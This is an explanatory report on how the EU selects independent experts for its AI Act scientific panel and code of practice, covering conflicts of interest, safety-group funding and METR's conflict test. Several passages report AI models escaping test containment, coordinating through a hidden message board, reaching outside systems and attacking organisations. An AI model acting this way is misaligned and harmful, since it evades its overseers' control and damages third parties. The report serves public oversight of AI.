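# Expertise and independence in appointing the EU's AI expert advisers

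## What EU AI expert advisers do and why their independence matters

The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make these models and relies on outside experts for some of the work. Independent experts drafted the code of practice that companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. Since June 2026, a scientific panel of 60 experts has advised the AI Office on enforcement. Panel members must know the technology well and be independent of the companies that build it, and it is hard to find people in this field who meet both conditions.

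*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office has to decide whether the two companies had contained their models carefully enough. For that it needs someone who has tested frontier models, the most capable at the time, and knows from practice how a model gets out of a sealed environment. Most people with that experience either worked for a company that makes such models or tested them from outside, with access that the company chose to give. So the person best placed to tell the AI Office that OpenAI's explanation is inadequate may be a former OpenAI employee, or may run a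 testing group that wants OpenAI to give it access again.

### Who advises whom

A company in OpenAI's position is legally a "provider". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, which reproduces the legal text, covers any person or body, including a public authority, that develops an AI system or general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It applies even if the product is free. The AI Office is legally the same as the Commission, so an expert who advises the AI Office advises the institution that can fine providers. The fines can be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

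Outside experts have had two roles in this system. The code chairs, a group of independent chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Their influence came through its wording, which sets out what a provider promises to test, document and report when it signs. The scientific panel came later and helps apply the rules to particular models and companies. Its members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their employers.

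Companies can argue their case in a separate body, the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the panel. Its members come from industry, civil society and academia (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and Agence Europe put their number at 174. The Forum is open about its members' interests. In November 2026 it elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The panel exists to give the AI Office advice that nobody has to discount for such interests, and it loses much of its value if its members are stakeholders too.

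| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | The Commission names the code chairs |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts the regulation that sets up the scientific panel |
| 16 June 2025 | The Commission opens a call for 60 panel members, with a deadline of 14 September |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints the panel and the Advisory Forum |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI |

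Eight and a half months passed between the application deadline and the appointments. The panel then had two months before the AI Office could begin enforcement.

### What the panel can do

Much of the panel's work is ordinary technical advice. The panel helps the AI Office develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models. On request, it also supports national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police products on sale in each country.

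The panel's advice on classification matters more, because a provider's duties depend on its model's class. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties. The Act defines this as a risk that arises from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also put a model in this class on other grounds, such as its number of users. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview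 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, without being asked. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. The alert must give reasons and the relevant facts. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the provider, evaluate the model, request changes, or close the alert. The AI Office may ask for more information before it treats the alert as complete.

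Sometimes the panel will need documents that only the provider holds. For each task, the Commission may appoint a member as rapporteur to lead the work, along with two contributors. The rapporteur can ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents or information from a provider, but only if at least a third of the members (20 on this panel) authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that the task cannot go ahead without the material and that the request covers only what the task needs. The AI Office weighs this against the provider's trade secrets and can refuse, giving its reasons. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read the material, and only for a limited time.

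A conflict of interest would do most damage when the member is a rapporteur. A biased member has only one of 60 votes on an alert, but a rapporteur frames the request for documents and is one of three people who see the answer. The other 57 members have to trust their reading of it. An expert with ties to a rival company would also be reading a competitor's confidential security practices.

Keeping conflicted members out of a vote could make it harder for a panel with many conflicts to issue an alert, even if every conflicted member behaved perfectly. The regulation requires a majority of all members and leaves further detail to the panel's rules of procedure. If ten members had to sit out a vote and the threshold stayed at 31, an alert would need votes from 31 of the remaining 50 members, or 62%.

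The Commission may also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must first consider whether the evaluation would compromise the member's other work for the panel. If it would, the Commission must give that other work to someone else.

Members work part-time. The Commission reimburses their travel but pays them only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the AI Office has requested, so they have to earn most of their living elsewhere. Each member lists jobs, grants, investments and similar ties in a public declaration of interests.

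### The panel's work in autumn 2026

The panel had real cases to consider almost immediately. The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By October the Commission had confirmed requests to more than 30 AI companies, and Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, Inside IT reported.

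On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, the subjects were incidents in which developers lost control of models, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing and why), and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. Few people outside AI companies have worked on any of these subjects with the newest models.

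By then, the summer's two incidents were the AI Office's most pressing business. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. After the October meeting, panel members contributed questions to the requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to say how often their models had breached containment, whether any incident had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk noted that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

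That is a modest formal role. The Commission's account mentions neither a request backed by 20 members nor a qualified alert, so the panel seems to have worked through informal advice. Such advice can still matter a good deal, because a company replying to a legal demand answers the questions it is asked, and whoever helps write them helps decide what the regulator finds out.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, with some members online. In the morning, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and invited members to propose topics. In the afternoon, members began to define their first areas of work: evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, manipulation and other social risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

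As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Some press reports in October used the word "investigating", but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or possibly January, according to Stanciuc.

One legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research activities. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers will argue over what the exemption means, and somebody also has to explain whether the companies were running an experiment or a routine check on a product close to release when the models got out. An adviser who has set up such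 tests could probably tell, while one who has only read about them might have to accept the company's description.

### Independence, impartiality and expertise

The rules distinguish several qualities that people often combine when they call a trustworthy expert "independent". A candidate can have any of these qualities without the others.

Independence means having no ties, such as a job or a contract, to anyone the advice affects. An engineer employed by Anthropic is not independent of Anthropic, even if she is fair-minded and often criticises the company. Independence depends on her circumstances, which can usually be checked from a contract or a payslip. The regulation applies this to the panel by banning members from employment and certain contracts with any provider during their term of office.

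An impartial adviser approaches a question without bias and gives outsiders no legitimate reason to suspect bias. A professor who has never taken money from any AI company is independent of OpenAI. But if he had written that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach was a lie, and the Commission then made him rapporteur on that breach, OpenAI could fairly object that he had reached his verdict before seeing the documents. Impartiality is harder to check than independence because it depends on both what the expert thinks and what a reasonable observer would think.

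Expertise is knowledge that fits the task. The European Commission's call for applicants asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience in fields such as model evaluation, cybersecurity and the measurement of computing power. A specialist in fundamental rights with no industry ties and no public quarrels may be the right adviser on discrimination but unable to tell whether a test environment had an obvious flaw.

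A conflict of interest is an interest that may compromise an expert's ability to advise in the public interest, or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so. The regulation also covers relevant circumstances of close family members, so an expert should declare a spouse's job at an AI provider. Not every such interest is grounds for rejecting a candidate under the regulation. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, is responsible for identifying and managing conflicts. It can manage them through recusal, which means keeping a member out of a particular discussion, task or vote.

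### Two ways to choose wrongly

The Commission can appoint an expert whose advice is biased. For example, a rapporteur who hopes to work for the company under examination after her term ends could favour it without lying, by leaving an important question out of the list she drafts. Members who never see the file would struggle to notice. Advice can also be biased against a company. Safety groups, the non-profits that study or test advanced AI for risks, often depend on philanthropic grants, and a critic could suspect that alarming findings help them raise money. An expert from such a group might push for an alert that the evidence does not support, and the provider would have to spend resources answering it.

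The Commission can also reject someone whose knowledge it cannot replace. A relevant question can then go unasked because nobody involved knows enough to think of it. The AI Office may close the matter after receiving complete and truthful answers to the questions it did send.

A bad appointment is easier for outsiders to see than a bad rejection. A journalist can find and report an adviser's shareholding, but nobody can report on a question that went unasked because the expert who would have thought of it was rejected. Officials who want to stay out of trouble therefore have a reason to prefer rejection, whether or not it does less harm. The rules also make a bad appointment easier to undo. The Commission can keep a member off a sensitive task, or dismiss one who no longer meets the conditions and choose a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants. That list doesn't help if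 the rules excluded the person who had the missing knowledge.

Which error is worse depends on how many people could do the job. Turning one candidate away does little harm if fifty experts without ties to providers could have asked the missing question. But if only three people could have asked it, and all three work for a provider, a strict independence rule means nobody on the panel will ask it.

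## Where frontier AI experts work and who pays them

Most people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models work for companies, universities or safety groups. They are hard to count directly because job titles don't show who has specific knowledge, such as how a model gets out of a sealed environment. The available figures are indirect and cover who builds the models, where new PhDs take jobs, and who pays for outside testing.

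### Company staff

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field. Universities built one, companies and universities built five together, and other kinds of organisation built two. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11. The count relies on Epoch AI, a research organisation that picks notable models by hand, using criteria such as advancing the state of the art or being highly cited, so it doesn't cover every model. But the selection would have to change enormously for universities to come close to companies.

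Of the 95 models, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and only two from Europe (one from Britain and one from France). EU officials who want someone with experience building such a model therefore have to look mainly at American and Chinese companies.

Outsiders can't close the gap by reading. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. Still, the number of models is only a rough measure of the number of experts. Testing whether a model can escape takes different skills from training one, and someone who has never trained a model can learn to test if a company lets her try.

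New researchers also go mostly to companies, though less so than a few years ago. In 2024, companies hired 288 of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada, universities 145 and governments nine, according to Stanford HAI's chapter on education. The companies' share was 65%, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. (The share is 62.75% if the total includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else.) Over those two years, the number joining companies rose only from 280 to 288, while the number joining universities rose from 79 to 145. The online summary of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) attributes all of the growth to academia, though by the chart's figures universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

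That is good news for the Commission, but any benefit will take time. The panel needs experienced people who have studied the newest models, and these are newly qualified people in North America who work across all areas of AI.

Salary is the most obvious tie between an expert and a company. An employee who helps the AI Office draft a damaging question about her own employer risks her job. The ban on panel members working for a provider deals with that case. Shares are a harder problem because people can keep them after they leave. In February 2026, soon after investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. So someone who left years ago may still have most of her savings in the company, and she would lose money if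 her advice led the Commission to restrict its best-selling model. She can remove this conflict by selling her shares. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded the testing group METR, has said that she sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce real or perceived conflicts with METR's work.

Barnes has also said that she signed a release with a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI. Later legal advice suggested that the agreement was probably unenforceable. Such a clause can keep a former employee quiet even if she has no remaining financial interest in the company or fondness for it. A disclosure form that covers income and investments could easily miss it.

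Hope of a future job leaves no record, and an expert who has it may not notice that she is being careful about what she writes. The worry that jobs and shares influence AI advisers' advice rests on reasoning about incentives. That reasoning is strong for a current employee and weaker for someone who left long ago and sold all her shares, but nobody has measured how much the advice changes in either case.

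### University researchers

Even a professor with a permanent post may need a company's goodwill to run her experiments, because research on frontier models takes computing power and, for some questions, access that only the developer can give.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the way large technology companies fund academic research with the way tobacco companies did. According to the paper, companies can use the money to improve their public image, influence university events and decisions, influence which questions individual scientists study, and find receptive academics they can make use of. Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could establish had at some time taken money from a large technology company.

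The study predates ChatGPT, and most of the companies it covers were not building anything like today's models. It also measured who had received money but did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers. Its most useful idea for the Commission is probably that funding can influence which questions researchers study. A researcher can report every result honestly and still spend ten years on problems that a company was willing to fund. If many candidates have done that, a panel of honest people could still lack anyone who has studied, for example, how a company might hide a failed safety test.

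More recent company money sometimes reaches researchers less directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has a pooled fund of more than £27 million for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which the grantmaking platform Manifund updated in November 2026, the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business alongside charitable funders, but nobody has published how much each gave. A professor with a grant from the fund therefore can't work out how much of her grant came from companies.

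Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic also promised $200 million towards a plan to help workers displaced by AI, starting with studies of the problems that AI adoption creates. One critic the magazine interviewed thought governments should research AI's benefits and harms themselves rather than leave it to the companies. Her point applies to the panel too, since independent experts may end up relying on research that a company has paid for.

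How much of academia is affected is disputed, and a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, supports both sides. The ICCL wrote to the Commission in September 2024 that AI companies had invested heavily to capture academia, citing Abdalla and Abdalla among others. The letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), also cites an American antitrust official's remark that truly neutral academic experts have become increasingly rare in many fields. But the ICCL assured the Commission, which it said helps to fund Europe's best academics, that it would have no difficulty finding an excellent and impartial panel. Both claims can be true only if AI companies have mostly not captured the academics whom European governments fund, and the letter gives no figures on this.

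### Safety groups and their funders

Safety groups give people outside the companies a way to work on frontier models. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two such groups to examine what had happened: Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff, so he has worked for both groups. The AI Office would struggle to find people who know the incident better than these three researchers.

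Redwood received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026), chief executive Alexander Berger said that work like Redwood's clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He added that governments have set up institutes to do similar work but have had trouble keeping staff.

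The funders in Manifund's table gave away about $570 million for AI safety in 2025, and Manifund expects them to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough. They add up Manifund's best guesses and count some money twice, because funders give to each other, and the 2026 figure for Coefficient Giving covers catastrophic risks in general. These are the six largest funders by expected giving in 2026:

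| Funder | Where its money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also makes for-profit investments | $30 million | $100 million |
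| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors; it refuses money from major AI companies and their staff | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35 million | $64 million |

Coefficient Giving alone provided about 70% of the 2025 total, and it intends to keep growing in 2027 and 2028, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Some safety groups have spread their risk by finding other donors. For example, the research group FAR.AI announced commitments from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But those funders include Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which now also has Moskovitz's money. The number of funders a group lists can therefore overstate the number of people who could cut off its income.

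Safety groups need access to models as well as money. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no payment from AI companies, but they let it run their models without charge, giving it what it describes as significant free tokens. A tester that offends a company could lose that access, or get it later and on worse terms than a friendlier rival. No published case shows METR softening a finding for this reason, but such softening would be hard to detect.

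Access to AI models has come with contracts that limited what testers could tell the public, whatever they privately thought. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against calling this work an audit. METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to release a model. METR still works with non-public material and sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). This includes information about its relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding. A METR researcher who joined the scientific panel might know the answer to a question from the AI Office but be unable to give it.

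### Financial interest and shared opinion

Suppose a researcher at a safety group believes that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that a funder who agrees pays her salary. She may have got the grant because she already held this view, which is at least as likely as the explanation a critic may give, that the grant led her to it. She may have held the view for ten years, and would still hold it if the funder went bankrupt.

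The two explanations call for different remedies. If the grant is the problem, she can give it up, or the AI Office can keep her off tasks that affect the funder, but neither step would change her opinion. The Commission should not want to exclude people for having opinions about the risks of AI, since experts who have studied the subject for years can be expected to have them. The problem arises when most of the panel arrives with the same opinion and nobody is there to argue with it. This is a problem with the panel's composition, and checking individual members' finances will not reveal it.

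Shared opinion is common in this field and has an identifiable history. Many of the people who worry about advanced AI, in companies and outside them, came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Its supporters have gravitated towards jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, particularly in safety, writes Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Coefficient Giving grew out of the same movement. Transformer makes the connection to independence: many of the organisations that watch companies like Anthropic employ people who see the world much as Anthropic's staff do. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving, as the article discloses.)

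A shared outlook can bias advice even when no one gains from it. Advisers who all expect AI to escape human control may examine that risk closely and give little time to discrimination by hiring software. They may also find a company's safety plan convincing because it addresses the questions they would have asked.

It is also easy to use against people. American officials who oppose AI regulation repeatedly attacked effective altruism in September 2026, and some of their critics took this as an attempt to discredit worries about AI risk in general. A provider that wanted to remove an inconvenient adviser in Brussels could try the same. The Commission will find such an attack much easier to answer if it has considered who pays an expert separately from what she believes.

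### The dispute over philanthropic money

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations that work on testing AI, has published an open letter on "embedded evaluators". These would be outsiders stationed at AI companies, much like resident inspectors at nuclear plants. One of the letter's conditions is that the evaluators be meaningfully independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), Bak-Coleman asked whether the Forum's own members would meet that condition.

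Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities launch organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators, and that staff move freely between all of these. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who heads a Forum member called Guidelight. Hedley has been an adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre with funding from the effective altruism movement, and the head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman grants that his map of connections is incomplete and that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern.

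He then asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity had a name like "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator called itself "Cleaner Futures". For the drug industry, he cites a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The review found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices favoured the sponsor's product more often than other studies did. This is evidence that money changes results, but it concerns manufacturers who pay for tests of their own products. An AI investor who gives to a charity that funds a testing group is two steps further from the tests. Money may still affect the results there, but the medical studies don't show whether it does.

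Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz and Tuna's holding was worth $500 million when they moved it into a non-profit vehicle, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). The couple had also given $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit arm in 2017. Tallinn has also invested in several other young AI companies, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He and Moskovitz are now the two funders of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, with about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation's interest is even clearer, since its wealth is a stake in OpenAI and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs its work on AI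 safety. By 1 November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of the safety grants that it said in June it was finalising.

Tallinn has publicly defended his approach, arguing that the founders of leading AI companies can raise money without him and that his returns pay for more safety work. He concedes that the criticism is fair.

#### Moving the shares

Funders can answer the critics by giving their shares away. The non-profit vehicle that took over Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake exists to reinvest the returns, so the couple no longer get richer if Anthropic does well, though their giving still benefits. A programme officer who hopes to fund twice as many projects next year has a reason to want a high share price, even though she won't personally profit from it.

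Coefficient Giving went further in October 2026. When it makes a charitable investment in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will now immediately donate any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation and keep no financial interest. This arrangement is cleaner because the people who decide on AI grants do not benefit from the profits. It applies only to investments made from then on, so it does not cover the older Anthropic stake.

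Bak-Coleman anticipated replies about charitable vehicles and about former employees who had sold their shares. He answered that his complaint concerns the structure as a whole and whether the public can trust it. That complaint is reasonable but hard to satisfy. If no divestment would be enough, then he objects to philanthropists with a history in AI funding this work at all, and he would have to name someone else to pay for it. He also dismisses as cranks those who claim that AI is about to destroy humanity. Part of his disagreement is therefore about whether the evaluators are right, and changing their funding could not resolve that.

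#### Keeping the donor at a distance

Another reply is that the donors don't choose the grants. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has no staff of its own and relies on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. But the couple co-founded Coefficient Giving and work closely with it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Berger told Smith that his organisation was definitely not "the Anthropic Foundation" and had less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others did. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

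That accusation is hard to test from outside, because a funder may have many reasons to turn down a group that wants to halt AI development, including a sincere belief that the group will fail. The pattern of Tallinn's giving counts against the simple explanation that he is protecting his investments. His published priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws, committees with a veto, and off-switches. If governments adopted these, they would probably cost Anthropic, and therefore Tallinn, a good deal of money.

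Funders sometimes react to what grantees say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant after the recipient made public statements that the fund found objectionable and contrary to its values. Manifund's account doesn't suggest that the statements concerned an AI company or a test result. Other grantees will still have noticed, especially any with a single large funder.

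#### Refusing company money

Safety groups disagree about whether to take money from the companies they study. METR refuses it, but Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in older and larger industries, under a conflict-of-interest policy. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on donations from AI company staff when Transformer examined the question in early 2026.

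That last gap will soon matter more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer calculated that those pledges would be worth about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its February valuation, or about 20 times what Manifund expects its funders to spend on AI safety in 2026. Much of the money may go to bed nets and political campaigns, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kind of non-profit that might review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company.

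*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how this could have an effect without anyone giving orders. Thousands of Anthropic employees read the same things, know the same people, own the same shares and consult the same advisers, so they tend to like the same charities. Those charities grow, while charities that annoy the employees don't. Every donor acts in good faith and every grantee says what it believes, but after some years the people with funding are mostly those whose views suited the donors. According to the essay, however, Anthropic's staff hold varied opinions, and the mechanism needs a fair amount of agreement among them. The prediction is plausible, but most of the donations have not yet happened.

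TNW raises a different worry about the grants. If the wealth behind them is in AI shares, a crash in those shares would reduce funding for outside scrutiny at a time when companies under financial pressure might be cutting corners.

#### Findings that companies dislike

Safety groups can also cite their publications as evidence of their independence. METR and Redwood reported that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a hidden message board before they reached systems outside the test environment. OpenAI probably did not welcome this finding, and a group that wanted only to please the company could have described the episode more vaguely.

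This is decent evidence that access and grants don't keep investigators silent. It is weaker evidence that they are independent, because OpenAI had already disclosed the breach and invited them in. A stronger test would be a finding that the company had hoped to keep secret, or one that embarrassed the investigators' own donors. Moreover, a report that a model is alarmingly capable doesn't necessarily hurt its developer, since customers pay for capable models. A report that the developer's safety staff had been careless would hurt it more.

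### METR's test for conflicts of interest

METR has a written standard for deciding when a conflict of interest matters, and Bak-Coleman quotes it as grounds for criticizing METR and its peers. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the people working on a risk assessment, and what each of those people contributed. They then ask whether publishing all of it would give a reasonable person with no link to METR "materially less trust in the assessment". METR undertakes to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

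The test has some sensible features. It depends partly on what the person did, so a researcher with OpenAI shares who fixed a broken chart is in a different position from one who wrote the conclusion. It also depends on an outsider's trust, so staff can't clear a colleague just because they know she is honest.

Some financial ties are easy to judge. If an evaluator held many OpenAI shares while writing the main finding on OpenAI, most readers would trust the finding less, and METR ought to take her off the work. Few readers would care if she had sold the shares three years earlier.

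METR's free tokens are harder to judge. No one can test a model without running it, but the company could withdraw the tokens at will, which might worry readers. METR could partly address that worry by publishing its terms of access.

METR's donors are harder to judge. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for recommending grants to it, and the fund's money comes from two early investors in Anthropic. Readers might want to know that when METR reports favourably on Anthropic or harshly on OpenAI, because damage to OpenAI could help Anthropic, its main rival. But METR has many donors. It does not name Coefficient Giving among them, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. That rule seems to have tightened during 2026. Early in the year, METR told Transformer that it refused donations from company executives and from people it worked with directly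 on major risk decisions, though it said it was stricter in practice.

The AI Office pays METR under a small contract for technical help with assessing loss-of-control risks. METR also receives free tokens from the companies that the office supervises. A provider could argue that a contractor of the AI Office has a reason to find the problems the office is looking for. Few people would find that argument convincing on its own, since public authorities hire experts all the time, but it shows that different readers can reach different answers when they apply the test. Whether a contract with a company would bar a group's staff from the scientific panel is a separate legal question.

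The result of this test depends on who counts as a reasonable person. METR wrote the test for conflicts of interest among individual staff, and METR itself judges how an outsider would react. Bak-Coleman, who is an outsider, applies it to whole organisations and their donors' investments, and he trusts the assessments less. METR's staff could reply that he is unusually sceptical, but they are poorly placed to judge that. The Commission would face the same difficulty if it used such a test for its own panel, and the outsiders it has to convince include the lawyers of the companies under investigation.

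## Choosing the chairs of the general-purpose AI code

The AI Office first had to judge experts' independence in the summer of 2024, when it needed people to write the code. It had little time, because the AI Act entered into force on 1 August and required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The AI Office held a call for candidates from 30 July to 25 August.

The idea of an independent chair came from an earlier EU code, on disinformation. Many auditors found its first version, from 2018, too weak, and the Commission then pushed the participants to appoint an independent academic to chair the process. Zenner and Kutterer (2024) recounted this history in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* while the AI Office was still choosing the chairs. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, and Cornelia Kutterer was managing director of the firm Considerati.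 They called the future chairs the "de facto pen holders" and considered the chairs' independence crucial to the code's credibility. They expected the search to be difficult because many leading AI safety experts worked outside the EU.

### What candidates had to show

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as individuals. Applicants did not have to be based in the EU or hold a doctorate. The AI Office chose the chairs itself.

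Candidates had to know the subject of at least one of the four working groups, which they could show through publications, research posts, professional experience or awards. They also had to show that they could do the job, for example through experience moderating large discussions or summarizing comments from many people. The work would take time every week from September 2024 to April 2025, with some intensive periods, and the AI Office would not pay for it.

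The call required "no financial interest or other interest, which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interests related to the drafting and send a CV. The AI Office said it "might" publish the declarations and CVs of those it appointed.

Shortly before the appointments, Voss and two fellow members of the European Parliament from other parties asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs. The Commission had not replied by the day it announced the names, according to Kroet (2024), in *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*.

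### What "absence of financial interests" covered

Two drafts of the code make the test sound stricter. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for qualities that included independence, "including absence of financial interests". The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeats the phrase. The first published draft mentions independence but not financial interests.

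The extra words must describe the test in the call rather than a new rule, because the AI Office had appointed everyone before any draft existed. The call's test was narrower. It excluded only financial interests that "could affect" a candidate's independence, and the AI Office had to decide which ones could. Suppose a professor's pension fund owns a few Microsoft shares. She has a financial interest, so the drafts' wording would seem to exclude her. Under the call she could probably still be a chair, because hardly anyone would expect such a small, indirect holding to influence what she writes.

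The call does not define "financial interest". It sets no threshold for shareholdings and does not mention research grants, consultancy fees or a spouse's salary. A current consultancy contract with Google would surely have counted. The term "other interest" is broad enough that the AI Office could also have rejected someone over a grant or a recent job, but the call did not require it to. Outsiders can therefore infer from the phrase in the drafts only that the AI Office found no financial interest it considered a problem. The chairs also presented the drafts in their own name, so the phrase is partly their description of themselves.

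### The thirteen experts and their employers

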